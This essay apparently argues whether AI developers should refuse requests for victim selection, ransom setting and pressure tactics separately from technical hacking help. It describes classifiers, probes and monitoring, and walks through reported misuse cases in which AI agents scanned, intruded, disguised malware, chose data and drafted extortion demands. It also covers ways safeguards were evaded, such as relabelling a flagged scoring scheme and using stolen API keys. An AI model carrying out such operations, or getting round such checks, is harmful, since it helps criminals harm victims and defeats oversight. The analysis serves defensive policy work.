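# Refusing the judgments in a harmful task separately from its technical work

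## The proposal and the background it needs

AI companies build their language models to decline some requests that would help a person harm others. For computer crime, many of the rules concern whether an answer would give technical help, such as finding a weakness in a system, writing malicious software or stealing data. A harmful operation also requires decisions, and one proposal is that models should handle requests for those decisions under a separate rule.

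A criminal who has broken into ten companies might ask a model for help in two separate conversations. In one, the criminal asks for a script that copies files from one machine to another. In the other, the criminal describes the ten companies and asks which would pay most to keep its files private. The script is a way to carry out a choice somebody has already made, and a system administrator might ask for the same script for ordinary work. The answer to the second request determines which company the criminal threatens.

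A technical request asks for code, commands or know-how that carries out a choice already made. A judgment request is one whose answer determines whom an operation harms, what it takes or demands, or how it pressures the victim. Such judgments include target selection (choosing or ranking the people, organisations or places to harm), valuation (estimating what stolen data, access or a victim's fear is worth, including setting a ransom) and pressure tactics (choosing the threat, leverage, timing or wording most likely to make a victim comply). Criminals already use models for both kinds of work. In the extortion operation that the AI company Anthropic tracks as GTG-2002, its model Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions", according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025).

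### How a model comes to decline a request

A refusal can come from the model itself or from software that the developer runs around it. The model's own refusals come from refusal training, which usually starts with a detailed written policy. The developer derives example requests and answers from the policy and trains the model on them, as *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes.

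*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains how OpenAI does this. OpenAI attaches the relevant policy to a sensitive prompt and has a reasoning model work through the policy before it answers. Another model judges the answers and discards the unsafe ones. OpenAI then trains the new model on the original prompts with the remaining reasoning and answers, but without the policy, so that the model learns to apply the policy without seeing it. During the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes answers, graders score them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

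OpenAI's older training method taught models to either comply or refuse, which works badly for dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The user may be planning a holiday show or building a bomb. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, a model trained with the older method, two versions of a similar question that asked for exactly the same information. The model answered the neutral version in full and refused the one that sounded more sinister.

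OpenAI's replacement, safe-completion, gives the model three options: a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, or a refusal that points to safer alternatives. During reinforcement learning, each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, *r* = *h* × *s*. A severe violation scores zero for safety, so it gets no reward however helpful it is. The policy behind the safety score is based on whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, a threshold OpenAI calls "meaningful facilitation".

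To treat judgments separately, a model must be able to decline part of a task. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, allows this. Claude need not give its reasons, but it must be open about not helping, and it must not pass off deliberately weak work as its best. Under these rules, a model could write the file-copying script, decline to rank the ten companies, and tell the user that it had declined.

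Classifiers are separate programs that label requests or answers as allowed or not and can block them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced Anthropic's original system, which used one classifier to read what the user typed and another to read the answer as the model produced it. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and harmful content. A developer can change the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers, so the method isn't limited to technical subjects.

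Checking inputs and outputs separately left gaps, because an answer in coded language can look innocent when the question isn't visible. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) closed part of the gap with a classifier that judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it. To save compute, the system screens in two stages. A probe, which is a simple calculation on the model's internal activity while it writes, runs on all traffic, and only the exchanges it marks as suspicious go on to a check that uses more compute. In a trial on real traffic, the full system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, against 0.38% for the original. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no hired attacker found a single method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions, which concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Few ordinary users ask anything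 close to those questions, so the low flag rate may not carry over to cybercrime, where attackers and defenders ask for much of the same help.

Anthropic's classifiers sort cybersecurity requests largely by technique. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the Fable 5.1 model, released in September 2026, may search for software vulnerabilities but may not develop exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. The safeguards send requests for exploit generation, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and some kinds of vulnerability scanning to the company's Opus models. A developer can vary the classifiers' strictness by customer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations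 with beneficial work in those fields must apply for Mythos.

Monitors watch a conversation, an agent's actions or an account over time, so they can catch what no single message reveals. VKTR reported that Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its Mythos-class models in June 2026, partly to detect attempts that unfold over several requests. Detection often leads to an account ban. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts that automated safeguards and human investigators had identified as breaking its rules on cyber activity. It then used what it had learned to update its classifiers and probes. In the GTG-2002 case, it also banned accounts and built a classifier for that type of activity.

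Bans are limited because they come after at least some of the harm and depend on identifying the account of the person responsible. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker who worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a model at the key owner's expense. The activity therefore appeared under the owners' names.

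Most of these safeguards don't apply to open-weight models. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without a company screening the exchange or being able to ban their account. The published model keeps its refusal training, but users can remove it with further training. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) counts this option among the advantages attackers have over defenders. Any rule about judgments would therefore apply mainly to models that companies host themselves.

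### What changes when the model is an agent

An agent is a model with tools and a goal. It runs a command, reads the result and picks the next step, sometimes for hours. An agent's output can itself be an action, whereas a chatbot's answer does nothing until a person acts on it. Linder and colleagues note that an organisation may want to let a model help with a task but not carry it out, and that their scheme for rating requests does not yet separate the two.

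The change is greater for judgments. A person talking to a chatbot has to ask which victim would pay most, and a classifier can read that question, but a person directing an agent may never ask it. Anthropic uses the phrase "vibe hacking" for operations in which people set a general goal, such as retrieving data from a broad set of targets, and leave the agent to assess each system, write and run the code, and repeat until the work is done. The agent may have to decide what is worth taking, and that judgment is then only implicit in the person's request for the whole operation.

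However, criminals who use AI for the technical work do not always let it make the decisions. In most of the cyber operations that Anthropic described in September 2026, AI carried out or coordinated the work, while people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic selected these cases as its most notable, so they are a poor guide to how common the pattern is, but they do show that a criminal can automate nearly all the technical work and still choose the targets.

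Refusals also do more harm in the middle of a long task. Campbell and colleagues point out that a person who is refused can rephrase the request or do the job by hand, but an agent defending a network may fail at that step, report the task complete and leave the system exposed.

### Two readings of the proposal

"Treat judgments separately" could mean two quite different policies.

On the added-safeguard reading, models would keep all their existing refusals, including those for malicious code, and developers would make them especially careful about target selection, valuation and pressure tactics. On the trade-off reading, developers would make models stricter about judgments and more permissive about code. A security tester would get more help with exploits, but the model would be stricter about helping anyone decide whom to attack or how much to demand.

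The trade-off reading is attractive because technical refusals often block people doing legitimate work. Campbell and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, took 2,390 real prompts from defenders in a US competition where student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, and 43.8% of those about hardening a system against attack. Prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, against 11.2% for prompts without them. Prompts stating that the work was authorised were also refused more often than those that didn't (21.8% against 11.6%). The models date from 2024, and the count treats vague, unhelpful answers as refusals, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current models turn defenders away. The underlying problem remains, because defenders still have to discuss attacks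 in order to stop them.

Commercial pressure pushes in the same direction. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because its safeguards kept intervening. Anthropic told users of its coding tool to expect around 60% fewer interventions per session from its cyber safeguards with Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's successor blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and Anthropic considers the safeguards as strong as before, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

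Anthropic attributed the September reduction to more precise classifiers and to its decision to permit vulnerability searches. Neither reason concerns judgments. A developer can relax its technical rules because they catch too many innocent people, and it can tighten its rules on judgments because those judgments do damage. Each change can be justified or rejected on its own, so anyone who reads them as a trade-off needs to explain why they are linked.

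Judging the policy under the added-safeguard reading means weighing the harm that refusing judgments prevents against the legitimate help that people lose. Under the trade-off reading, two more quantities matter, namely what legitimate users gain from freer technical help and what attackers gain from it. Proof that a model's advice on ransoms makes extortion worse would support refusing the advice. It would not settle whether code should be easier to get for attackers who choose their own victims and want only the code. The four quantities do interact, since a refusal that stopped an operation outright would also make the code behind it useless, but whether criminals respond to refusals that way needs separate evidence.

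A rival approach focuses on technical content. Linder and colleagues, most of them at the security company Irregular, propose that developers set aside a user's stated purpose, which is easy to fake, and rate the substance of each request on five scales: how much of an attack the answer would perform, how harmful that attack could be, how much expertise the answer contains, how much it would help defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for such things. Ranking ten companies by ability to pay takes almost no security expertise, so it would score low on that scale, and whether a developer refused it would depend on the weight given to the other four.

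### The argument in five premises

The case for separate treatment rests on five claims.

1. **People and classifiers can tell judgment requests from technical requests.** Someone who reads a request, or follows an agent's task, can determine reliably enough to act on it whether the answer settles whom an operation harms, what it takes or demands, or how it presses the victim.

2. **Supplying the judgment adds substantial harm.** The operation does more damage with the model's judgment than it would have done had the criminal decided unaided. This is a claim about uplift, which Anthropic defines as how much more harm someone causes with AI than without it, and which it assesses by speed, scale and depth. Here the uplift in question comes from the decision alone, apart from any code.

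3. **Judgment requests have fewer innocent uses than technical requests.** Of all the people who ask a model to rank victims or price stolen data, a smaller share have a legitimate purpose than of those who ask for a script, so a refusal turns away fewer people who deserved an answer.

4. **Whoever decides bears more responsibility than whoever supplies the means.** Choosing the victim is morally worse than providing a tool to a person who has already chosen. If so, a model that picks the victim, or the company that runs it, is more deeply involved in the wrong than one that wrote the code.

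5. **A refusal aimed at judgments would survive rewording and splitting.** A criminal could not recover the same judgment by dressing the question up as market research, say, or by a decomposition attack, which splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless.

The claims about harm and innocent uses together form a case that the safeguard would do more good than harm. The claim about responsibility is a moral reason that could hold even if the total harm barely changed, for instance if the criminal would have made the same decision without help. The remaining claims, about telling requests apart and withstanding evasion, concern whether anyone could build the safeguard.

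The added-safeguard reading needs only weak versions of most of these premises. If a determined criminal sometimes extracts a judgment by rewording a request, the existing technical refusals still apply. Innocent uses need only be few enough that the refusals do more good than harm, whether or not they are rarer than innocent uses of code. The trade-off reading removes some of the technical refusals, so the refusal of judgments has to hold under pressure. The harm it prevents, plus the gain to legitimate users, also has to exceed the harm caused by the extra technical help. This reading needs a stronger moral premise too. A person who sells a weapon to a known murderer may be less to blame than the murderer and still have done something seriously wrong, so a ranking of responsibility is not enough to make it permissible for a model to supply the means.

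## What counts as a judgment and what counts as technical work

Whether people and classifiers can tell judgment requests from technical requests depends first on how the two are defined. Security researchers and armed forces already use terms such as "target selection", but not always in the sense relevant here.

### Definitions

Target selection means choosing who or what an operation harms, so it doesn't include choosing among the files of a victim somebody has already picked. GTG-5004, a criminal in Britain, used Claude to write ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Anthropic's August 2025 report lists "target selection" among the program's features, but there the term means finding drives and folders to encrypt, which the program does the same way on every computer without choosing the victims.

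*Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine on targeting, uses the term more broadly to cover both selecting and ranking targets and matching a suitable response to each. Once a commander has chosen a bridge, finding a weapon that can destroy it is technical work. Under the doctrine, a target's importance depends on what it could contribute to the commander's objectives. Similarly, a thief and a spy would rank the same ten companies differently because their purposes differ, so a model can't pick the "best" one without assuming a purpose.

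Operations that don't involve a break-in can still involve target selection. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a Chinese government-aligned operation had tried to recruit informants on Uyghur armed units in Syria, and that Claude had scored candidates by how approachable they seemed.

The clearest example of valuation is setting a ransom, which *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017) treats as a pricing problem. The amount depends on what victims are willing to pay, not on how the software locks their files. Valuation also includes deciding which records are worth stealing, since that depends on what somebody would pay to have them or keep them private.

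Pressure tactics can overlap with target selection because some tactics add victims. A criminal who threatens to report a hospital to its regulator pressures the hospital, while one who threatens to publish the hospital's records also puts its patients at risk.

### Two tests

Two questions separate these judgments from the work around them.

1. **The outcome test.** Would a different answer change whom the operation harms, or how badly?
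2. **The separation test.** Could the requester have stated the choice in advance and asked only for its execution?

A request is a judgment request if the answer to both questions is yes and the requester has left the choice open. Suppose a criminal has broken into ten companies and asks which would pay the most. If the model ranked a law firm first instead of a hospital, the criminal would threaten the law firm. The criminal could also have picked the law firm and asked only for help with the rest. Both answers are yes and the criminal has left the choice to the model, so this is a judgment request.

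Neither test is enough alone. A request for code can pass the outcome test, because a program that runs on every machine does more damage than one that crashes on half of them. But it fails the separation test, because the criminal could specify working code in advance only by writing it, which would leave nothing to ask for. Choosing which command to try next passes the separation test, because the criminal could have specified the command. It usually fails the outcome test, though, because if two commands open the same server, the victim and the damage are the same.

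"Could" means only that the criminal was able to fix the choice, even if they would have chosen badly. Someone who knows nothing about a company's finances can still name a sum. Their ignorance makes the model's estimate more useful to them, but the estimate is still a judgment. A criminal can also fix a choice with a rule that leaves nothing to weigh, such as "every company on this list". The model then only finds facts or carries out steps, without choosing a victim.

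American courts have had to draw a similar line. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for some injuries but exempts "discretionary functions". In *Berkovitz by Berkovitz*, a 1988 case about a child who caught polio from a vaccine, the U.S. Supreme Court limited the exemption to acts that involve judgment or choice and rest on public policy considerations. The exemption covered officials' decision about how to test the vaccine because they had a choice, as LSU Law's *Ministerial Tasks* explains. It did not cover their failure to follow regulations that left them no choice.

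The court needed two conditions because requiring only a choice would exclude almost nothing. As a lawyer later argued before the U.S. Supreme Court in *US v Gaubert* (1991), every act has some element of choice. The justices held in that case that the exemption can also cover decisions in the day-to-day supervision of a savings institution. The level at which someone makes a decision therefore doesn't determine what kind of decision it is. Similarly, a model may make a judgment during a routine task, and a choice that looks like high-level planning may concern only which tool to use.

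### Autonomy, skill and tactics

Whether a model made the judgments in a harmful task is separate from how much it did unsupervised, which accounts of AI misuse often emphasize. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision, so developers can give very different amounts of it to agents with the same capabilities and the same request. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also separates autonomy from capability, and defines capability as how well an agent performs on benchmarks. A chatbot that answers a single question about which company would pay the most has hardly any autonomy, but its answer can determine the victim.

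*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions that can be automated: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A single system can automate each function to a different degree, from not at all to fully. Ranking potential victims belongs under target selection, although this scheme could class it as analysis because a person remains free to ignore the ranking. A criminal who attacks whichever company is ranked first has left the choice of target to the model.

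An AI can work with a lot of autonomy while humans make the main judgments, as happened in the espionage campaign of GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in an operation against roughly 30 organisations. Human operators entered the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. In one database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to 20 minutes, including the time spent on that final choice. Claude also made some of the judgments, because it sorted the stolen data by intelligence value, which is part of valuation, before the operator saw it.

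More autonomy does not always mean more harm. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that "autonomy and harm are separate axes", and that a person had directed every step in several of the most serious intrusions it described.

A model can supply technical skill without making the judgments in a harmful task. The ransomware seller GTG-5004 apparently could not write encryption or fix faults without Claude, yet sold ransomware packages on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Claude provided nearly all the programming skill, but buyers had to find their own victims. A model can also supply judgment with little technical work, since setting a ransom may take some accounting but no programming.

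Tactical choices are harder to classify. Anthropic wrote that Claude made "tactical and strategic decisions" for GTG-2002, such as how to penetrate networks, which data to take and how to craft the extortion demands. Under the two tests, choosing the data and designing the demands are judgments. Choosing how to get into a network is usually technical work, but it can also be a judgment. Suppose one route into a hospital's systems would shut down equipment and another would not. The choice between them passes both tests, because it changes how badly the attack hurts patients and the criminal could have specified the route. A developer whose only categories of judgment were target selection, valuation and pressure tactics would miss it.

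### GTG-2002 stage by stage

The GTG-2002 operation included every kind of work discussed so far. One criminal, using Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, may have affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal stole data and threatened to publish it, but did not lock any files. Anthropic divides the operation into five phases, which are labelled below using the two tests.

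| Phase | What Claude did | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Finding ways in | Scanned thousands of remote-access points and sorted the results by country and technology | Technical |
| Breaking in | Helped during live intrusions and gathered credentials | Technical |
| Avoiding detection | Wrote malicious software and disguised it | Technical |
| Taking data | Chose which data to take, extracted it and organised it for profit | Mixed |
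| Extortion | Worked out sums, devised threats and produced the ransom notes | Mostly judgment |

The opening phase can be called technical, even though it produced the victims, because the targeting was opportunistic. Claude searched for exposed systems and the criminal went after what turned up, so nobody had to weigh a church against a clinic. The criminal had also written Claude an instruction file that included a framework for prioritising targets, so at least part of the rule for choosing victims came from the criminal. It is less clear who narrowed the list afterwards. Anthropic's mock-up of a session summary includes several abandoned targets and a main focus on one government financial institution, but does not show who made that decision.

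The next two phases involved many choices, all about how to carry out the attack. When security software caught one version of the malware, Claude proposed other ways to hide it. Each attempt was for the same intrusion against the same victim. This help was serious, and existing rules against writing malicious software cover it, but it did not determine whom the criminal would extort or for how much.

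In data theft, the two kinds of work begin to mix. Copying records out of a network is technical. Deciding which records to copy is a judgment about their value, and here it also affected who would suffer, because the stolen material included patients' records, bank details and social security numbers. The criminal could have told Claude to take only contracts, for example, but Claude "was allowed" to make such decisions itself (Anthropic, 2025).

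By the last phase, most of what Claude contributed was judgment. It analysed victims' finances to decide how much to demand, from $75,000 to more than $500,000. It tailored threats to the regulations in each victim's industry and set deadlines with penalties for delay. It also drew up what Anthropic calls "profit plans", which compared blackmailing the organisation with selling its data or extorting the individuals named in it. Extorting individuals would mean selecting targets again, this time among employees, donors or patients. The little technical work that remained was formatting the extortion notes and making them appear on the victims' machines.

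Anthropic's descriptions of the case differ on how much control the criminal kept. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Jacob Klein, who heads the company's threat intelligence team, as saying that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". Three months after the case became public, Anthropic wrote that humans had "remained very much in the loop" in it. Both can be true, since a person can direct an operation that a model carries out from start to finish. Neither establishes whether the criminal changed the sums Claude proposed. A criminal who asks for a figure has asked for a judgment even if they later overrule it, so any changes wouldn't affect how the request is labelled, but they matter a great deal for estimating how much harm Claude's judgment added.

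### Judgments written into code

The GTG-2002 labels depend on seeing a choice and its result together. Software can separate the two, because a programmer may write a rule for choosing victims long before anyone runs it on real ones.

In GTG-17002, a case Anthropic described in September 2026, a researcher in China used Claude to build about 16 software modules for electronic warfare and for suppressing air defences. Anthropic linked the researcher to military research institutions. The work went through 12 versions. The finished software ranked an opponent's radars, missile sites, command posts and communications nodes by value and vulnerability, and identified which to suppress first. It also assigned jamming flights to targets over campaigns lasting several days. Partway through, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, an early-warning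 radar site and major air bases.

Such a module is code, but it contains a judgment about what makes one target worth more than another, and a different judgment would put a different site at the top of the list. If the researcher specified how to score each target, Claude implemented a judgment the researcher had already made. If the researcher asked only for a program that ranks targets by value, Claude had to decide what "value" meant and so made the judgment itself. It is unclear from Anthropic's account which of these happened.

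The American military draws the same distinction in its targeting cycle. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's description of the cycle, a commander issues priorities in the first phase, and staff develop and rank targets in the second. Matching capabilities to targets and the commander's decision come later. Writing a program that ranks targets by the commander's stated priorities is staff work, but a programmer who invents the priorities takes over part of the commander's role.

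Philosophers have found similar choices in ordinary software. Kraemer, van Overveld and Peterson, in *Is there an ethics of algorithms?*, discuss programs that analyse medical images and need a threshold for counting a cell as diseased. A low threshold produces more false alarms and a high one misses more disease. The right setting depends partly on which error the designer would rather avoid, so competent designers with different values could reasonably write different programs. *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2023) extends the point to machine learning, arguing that values enter through design choices inside the program as well as through the data and the decisions made with the results.

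Checking requests for lists of victims isn't enough of a safeguard, because a model could write the scoring formula using invented data and the user could add the real targets later. GTG-17002 also ran a separate model on an internal network and connected the software to it. Rankings produced there don't have to pass through Anthropic's systems, so Anthropic's classifiers would have no request to check.

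In other cases, the person is further removed from the choice. GTG-27005, a group of probable freelancers in Russia, used Claude to write code for a swarm of attack drones. In their design, a separate small language model on board could select targets, including people, and order a detonation with no human involved. In a smaller case, a member of a Russian-language hacking forum used Claude to sort browsing records stolen from infected computers into categories and build profiles of the owners. Anthropic counts this as a step towards prioritising victims. The categories already reflected someone's view of which habits were worth knowing about.

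### Neutral rankings and dictated threats

Judgments can also be hard to spot in requests that contain no code. Suppose a user asks a model to rank ten companies by cash reserves. An investor, a supplier worried about unpaid bills and an extortionist could all make this request in the same words. The outcome test depends on whether the answer would change whom an operation harms, so neither a person nor a classifier can apply it without context showing whether there is an operation. If the user has just explained that they hold stolen data from all ten companies, a reader can tell that the ranking is for choosing whom to extort.

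Labelling a request as judgment or technical work is awkward even when its purpose is plain. The extortionist who asks for companies' cash reserves has already decided to go after the richest first and needs only the figures. In GTG-2002, the criminal similarly set the rule for choosing targets, and the search for exposed systems found whoever met it. Under the separation test, both are technical requests. "Which of these would pay most?" is a judgment request, because the model must decide how to weigh wealth against, say, insurance or fear of publicity. Yet it could lead to the same victim as the request for cash reserves. A model with a safeguard that covered only judgments would refuse to say who would pay most but would still provide the cash reserves, unless a more general rule against helping an evident crime covered both requests.

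Neutral wording can also disguise a judgment. A Russian-speaking operator running a propaganda network in the Central African Republic had Claude score staff articles against political criteria and recommend whom to dismiss. When Claude flagged the political weighting, the operator relabelled it in neutral terms and kept the scoring, according to Anthropic. The judgment was in the weights, so anyone comparing the two versions could see that nothing important had changed. It would have been harder to detect from the relabelled version alone.

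A request to draft a threat can be mostly execution. If the user supplies the victim, the sum, the deadline and the damaging fact, and asks the model only to write the letter, the user has already made the main choices. A Kenyan political campaign that Anthropic disrupted followed this pattern. Its operator decided on the messages first, then had Claude turn them into batches of 50 posts that looked like spontaneous public opinion. Claude added volume and a natural tone but did not choose the political line.

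In an extortion letter, however, the wording is itself one of the pressure tactics. A user who asks the model to translate a finished letter has already chosen how to apply pressure, but one who asks for whatever tone will frighten a particular victim into paying leaves part of that choice to the model. Ordinary drafting falls between these cases, because the model picks words that the user could have specified only by writing the letter. The separation test works well for code, where the instructions and the finished program are plainly different things, but less well for persuasion, where phrasing can be both the execution and the tactic. Writing the letter would be unacceptable even if it counted as technical work, because the user is asking for help with extortion.

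### How far the first premise holds

Someone who can see a whole operation can distinguish requests for judgment from requests for technical work fairly well. Investigators reading the GTG-2002 records could separate the network scanning from the ransom calculations, even though one agent did both. The same approach can work on a running agent, provided the monitor records the agent's choices as well as what the user typed.

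A classifier that reads one message at a time has a harder task because it may not see that a company ranking will be used to select targets, or that a scoring formula will later be applied to data to produce a list of victims. More context would help with the ranking, but the data for the formula may not exist yet when the model writes the code. Persuasive writing is hard to classify even with full context, since reviewers who agree on every fact could still disagree about whether a phrase was drafting or pressure.

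These are worked examples. A developer would still have to measure how often trained reviewers using the two tests agree with one another, and how often a classifier agrees with them. The developer could tolerate fewer errors under the trade-off reading. If developers loosen the rules for technical work, a program containing a ranking formula could qualify for the looser treatment, so they would need to check what judgments the code contains before treating it as technical work.

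## How much harm a delegated judgment adds

The uplift from a delegated judgment is only the difference that the model's answer makes to the harm. Suppose a criminal asks a model how much to demand from a hospital, demands that sum and gets the money. The model had a part in serious harm to the hospital, but the criminal might have chosen a similar sum without help or got one from another model.

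Nobody can run the same attack with and without a model's judgment to measure the harm it adds, so the evidence is indirect. One starting point is how often criminals delegate these judgments to a model, because a refusal can only prevent harm from judgments that people request.

### Who decides in recorded operations

Hackers mostly keep the main decisions for themselves. In the cyber operations that Anthropic described in September 2026, they chose the targets, reviewed the stolen data, and stayed heavily involved in making money from what they found. GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group, set up AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it, but a person still made each targeting decision.

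The same was true of GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage campaign. In one example from Anthropic, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a weakness and breaking in. The operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. The operator's decision determined whether the attack went ahead, so Claude's 80 to 90% share of the tactical work is a poor measure of its share of the harm. Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes presented publicly available information as a critical discovery, so the operators had to check its claims.

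Attackers delegate more once they are inside a victim's network. Several criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters, which Anthropic tracks as GTG-50014, gave AI agents a general goal and left the details to them. The operators often did not understand the victim's systems well enough to find the valuable information themselves. But when technical work takes little effort, attackers can copy everything and have less need to decide what is valuable. After breaking into one software provider, an affiliate of the group extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of the provider's customers.

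People who choose the target themselves may do so because they don't trust the model, because they care a great deal about whom they attack, or because the choice takes so little time that delegating it saves almost nothing. If the reason is mistrust, criminals will delegate more as models improve, but better models won't change much if people keep the choice because it takes only a few minutes. Anthropic's cases don't show which reason matters most.

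Anthropic argues that AI autonomy lowers the skill and labour an attack requires "while leaving potential payoffs largely unchanged". If models had been picking richer victims or setting better ransoms, payoffs should have risen. This suggests that most of the uplift so far has come from technical work, although Anthropic gives no figures for what the criminals earned. It adds that easier attacks make it worthwhile to target victims who previously weren't worth the effort. Technical help can therefore change who gets hurt even if nobody asks the model to choose the victims.

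These conclusions come from Anthropic's cyber cases. In its surveillance cases, governments and their contractors delegated more of the judgment. An Iranian unit used Claude to analyse more than 150,000 tweets and pick out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. In China, a user linked to a police academy got guidance from Claude that assigned ten private citizens to categories of state "control", such as coercive questioning and close monitoring. It is unclear whether Claude or the user selected the ten, but the category determined what the police would do to each person.

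In surveillance, delegating judgments to an AI may mainly increase how many are made. A Chinese intelligence unit that monitors religious groups once needed many teams of analysts. Anthropic reports that a single office now produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. Each investigation might be no better than an analyst's, but the unit can investigate people it previously had no time for.

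### The 832 banned accounts

Anthropic picked those cases because they were notable. The 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse over one year give a broader picture. They are not a random sample either, because Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, included only accounts with enough detail to compare against MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. They summarized each account's activity and matched the summary to the catalogue, which gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

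They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which combines the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution to the harm the user requested, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any factor makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead. Suppose someone uses Claude to write working malicious software, but there's no sign that anyone has deployed it. Multiplying by zero impact would give a score of zero, while adding keeps the other two parts and flags the account. The drawback is that the score measures how concerning a case is rather than how much harm it did.

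The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also saw more users, including some with low or moderate skills, asking for help with live operations inside a victim's network.

A user's technical skill was only weakly related to risk. Skill is part of the risk score, so Guru and colleagues removed it before making the comparison. Its correlation with the rest of the score was 0.28, which means that skill accounts for roughly 8% of the variation. The number of techniques a user asked about had a similarly weak correlation with risk, at 0.27.

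Judgment does not necessarily explain the rest. The best single marker of a high-risk account was a technical activity, lateral movement, which means using one compromised machine to reach others. The 54 accounts that used AI for it had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The published analysis does not measure whether the user or the model chose the victim or set the ransom, and the MITRE catalogue has no category for decisions an AI makes without human involvement.

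GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, although it used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues attribute the higher score to how the attackers had Claude link the stages of an attack, deciding as it went what to do next and which data to collect. This combines technical work and judgment, and a single score can't show how much each contributed. But people chose the campaign's targets, so an operation can receive the maximum score without leaving the most important judgment to the model.

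### Two ransomware investigations

Two security companies have described ransomware attacks in which AI seems to have run much of the operation. Both accounts depend partly on inference, and AI may not have made some of the decisions they attribute to it.

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what the cloud security company Sysdig considers the first extortion operation that a language model ran from start to finish. Sysdig captured more than 600 pieces of code that the attacker sent to the victim's systems. It inferred that a model was in charge partly from how quickly the attacker corrected errors and partly from the comments in the code, which explained each step in plain language.

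One comment described certain databases as "High-ROI" (high return on investment) just before the code deleted them. The model seems to have judged their value itself, but Sysdig couldn't see the agent's instructions, so a person may have told it how to rank the databases. The model might also have chosen them in some other way and added the label afterward.

In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Clark says that a person set up the operation, provided its servers and "chose a victim". "End-to-end" therefore describes only the attack once it was under way. The Decoder's *jadepuffer is the first agentic ransomware operation* notes that neither the victim, the police nor any other security firm had confirmed Sysdig's account, and that Sysdig sells products for detecting such attacks.

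The agent also handled the extortion badly. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records with a random key that it displayed once and never saved or sent anywhere, so the victim could not have recovered them even by paying, Clark says. According to a comment, the attacker had backed up the deleted databases, but Sysdig found no evidence of a backup. The payment address appears as an example in Bitcoin's documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data instead of using the criminal's own.

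The security company ZeroFox considers this a general problem and expects autonomous agents, for now, to produce extortion demands that don't work. A demand that can't be met earns less once victims find out, but the victims are still harmed. If the agent did decide which databases to destroy, its judgment made the attack worse for the victim without clearly making it more profitable. Estimates of uplift that count only the criminal's income would miss that harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* reports that the attacker returned to the same server in July with a program designed to destroy AI models.

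In the second case, an affiliate of the ransomware group 3AM attacked a group of schools in the UK in September 2026. Baciu, in *3AM Hits European Schools*, reports the security company Bitdefender's conclusion that a person and an AI had shared the work. The main evidence is timing. When a command failed, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the attacker had changed one detail or rewritten the whole command. A person would normally take longer over a complete rewrite. Starting a new task took minutes, which suggests that a person chose each task and a model handled the retries.

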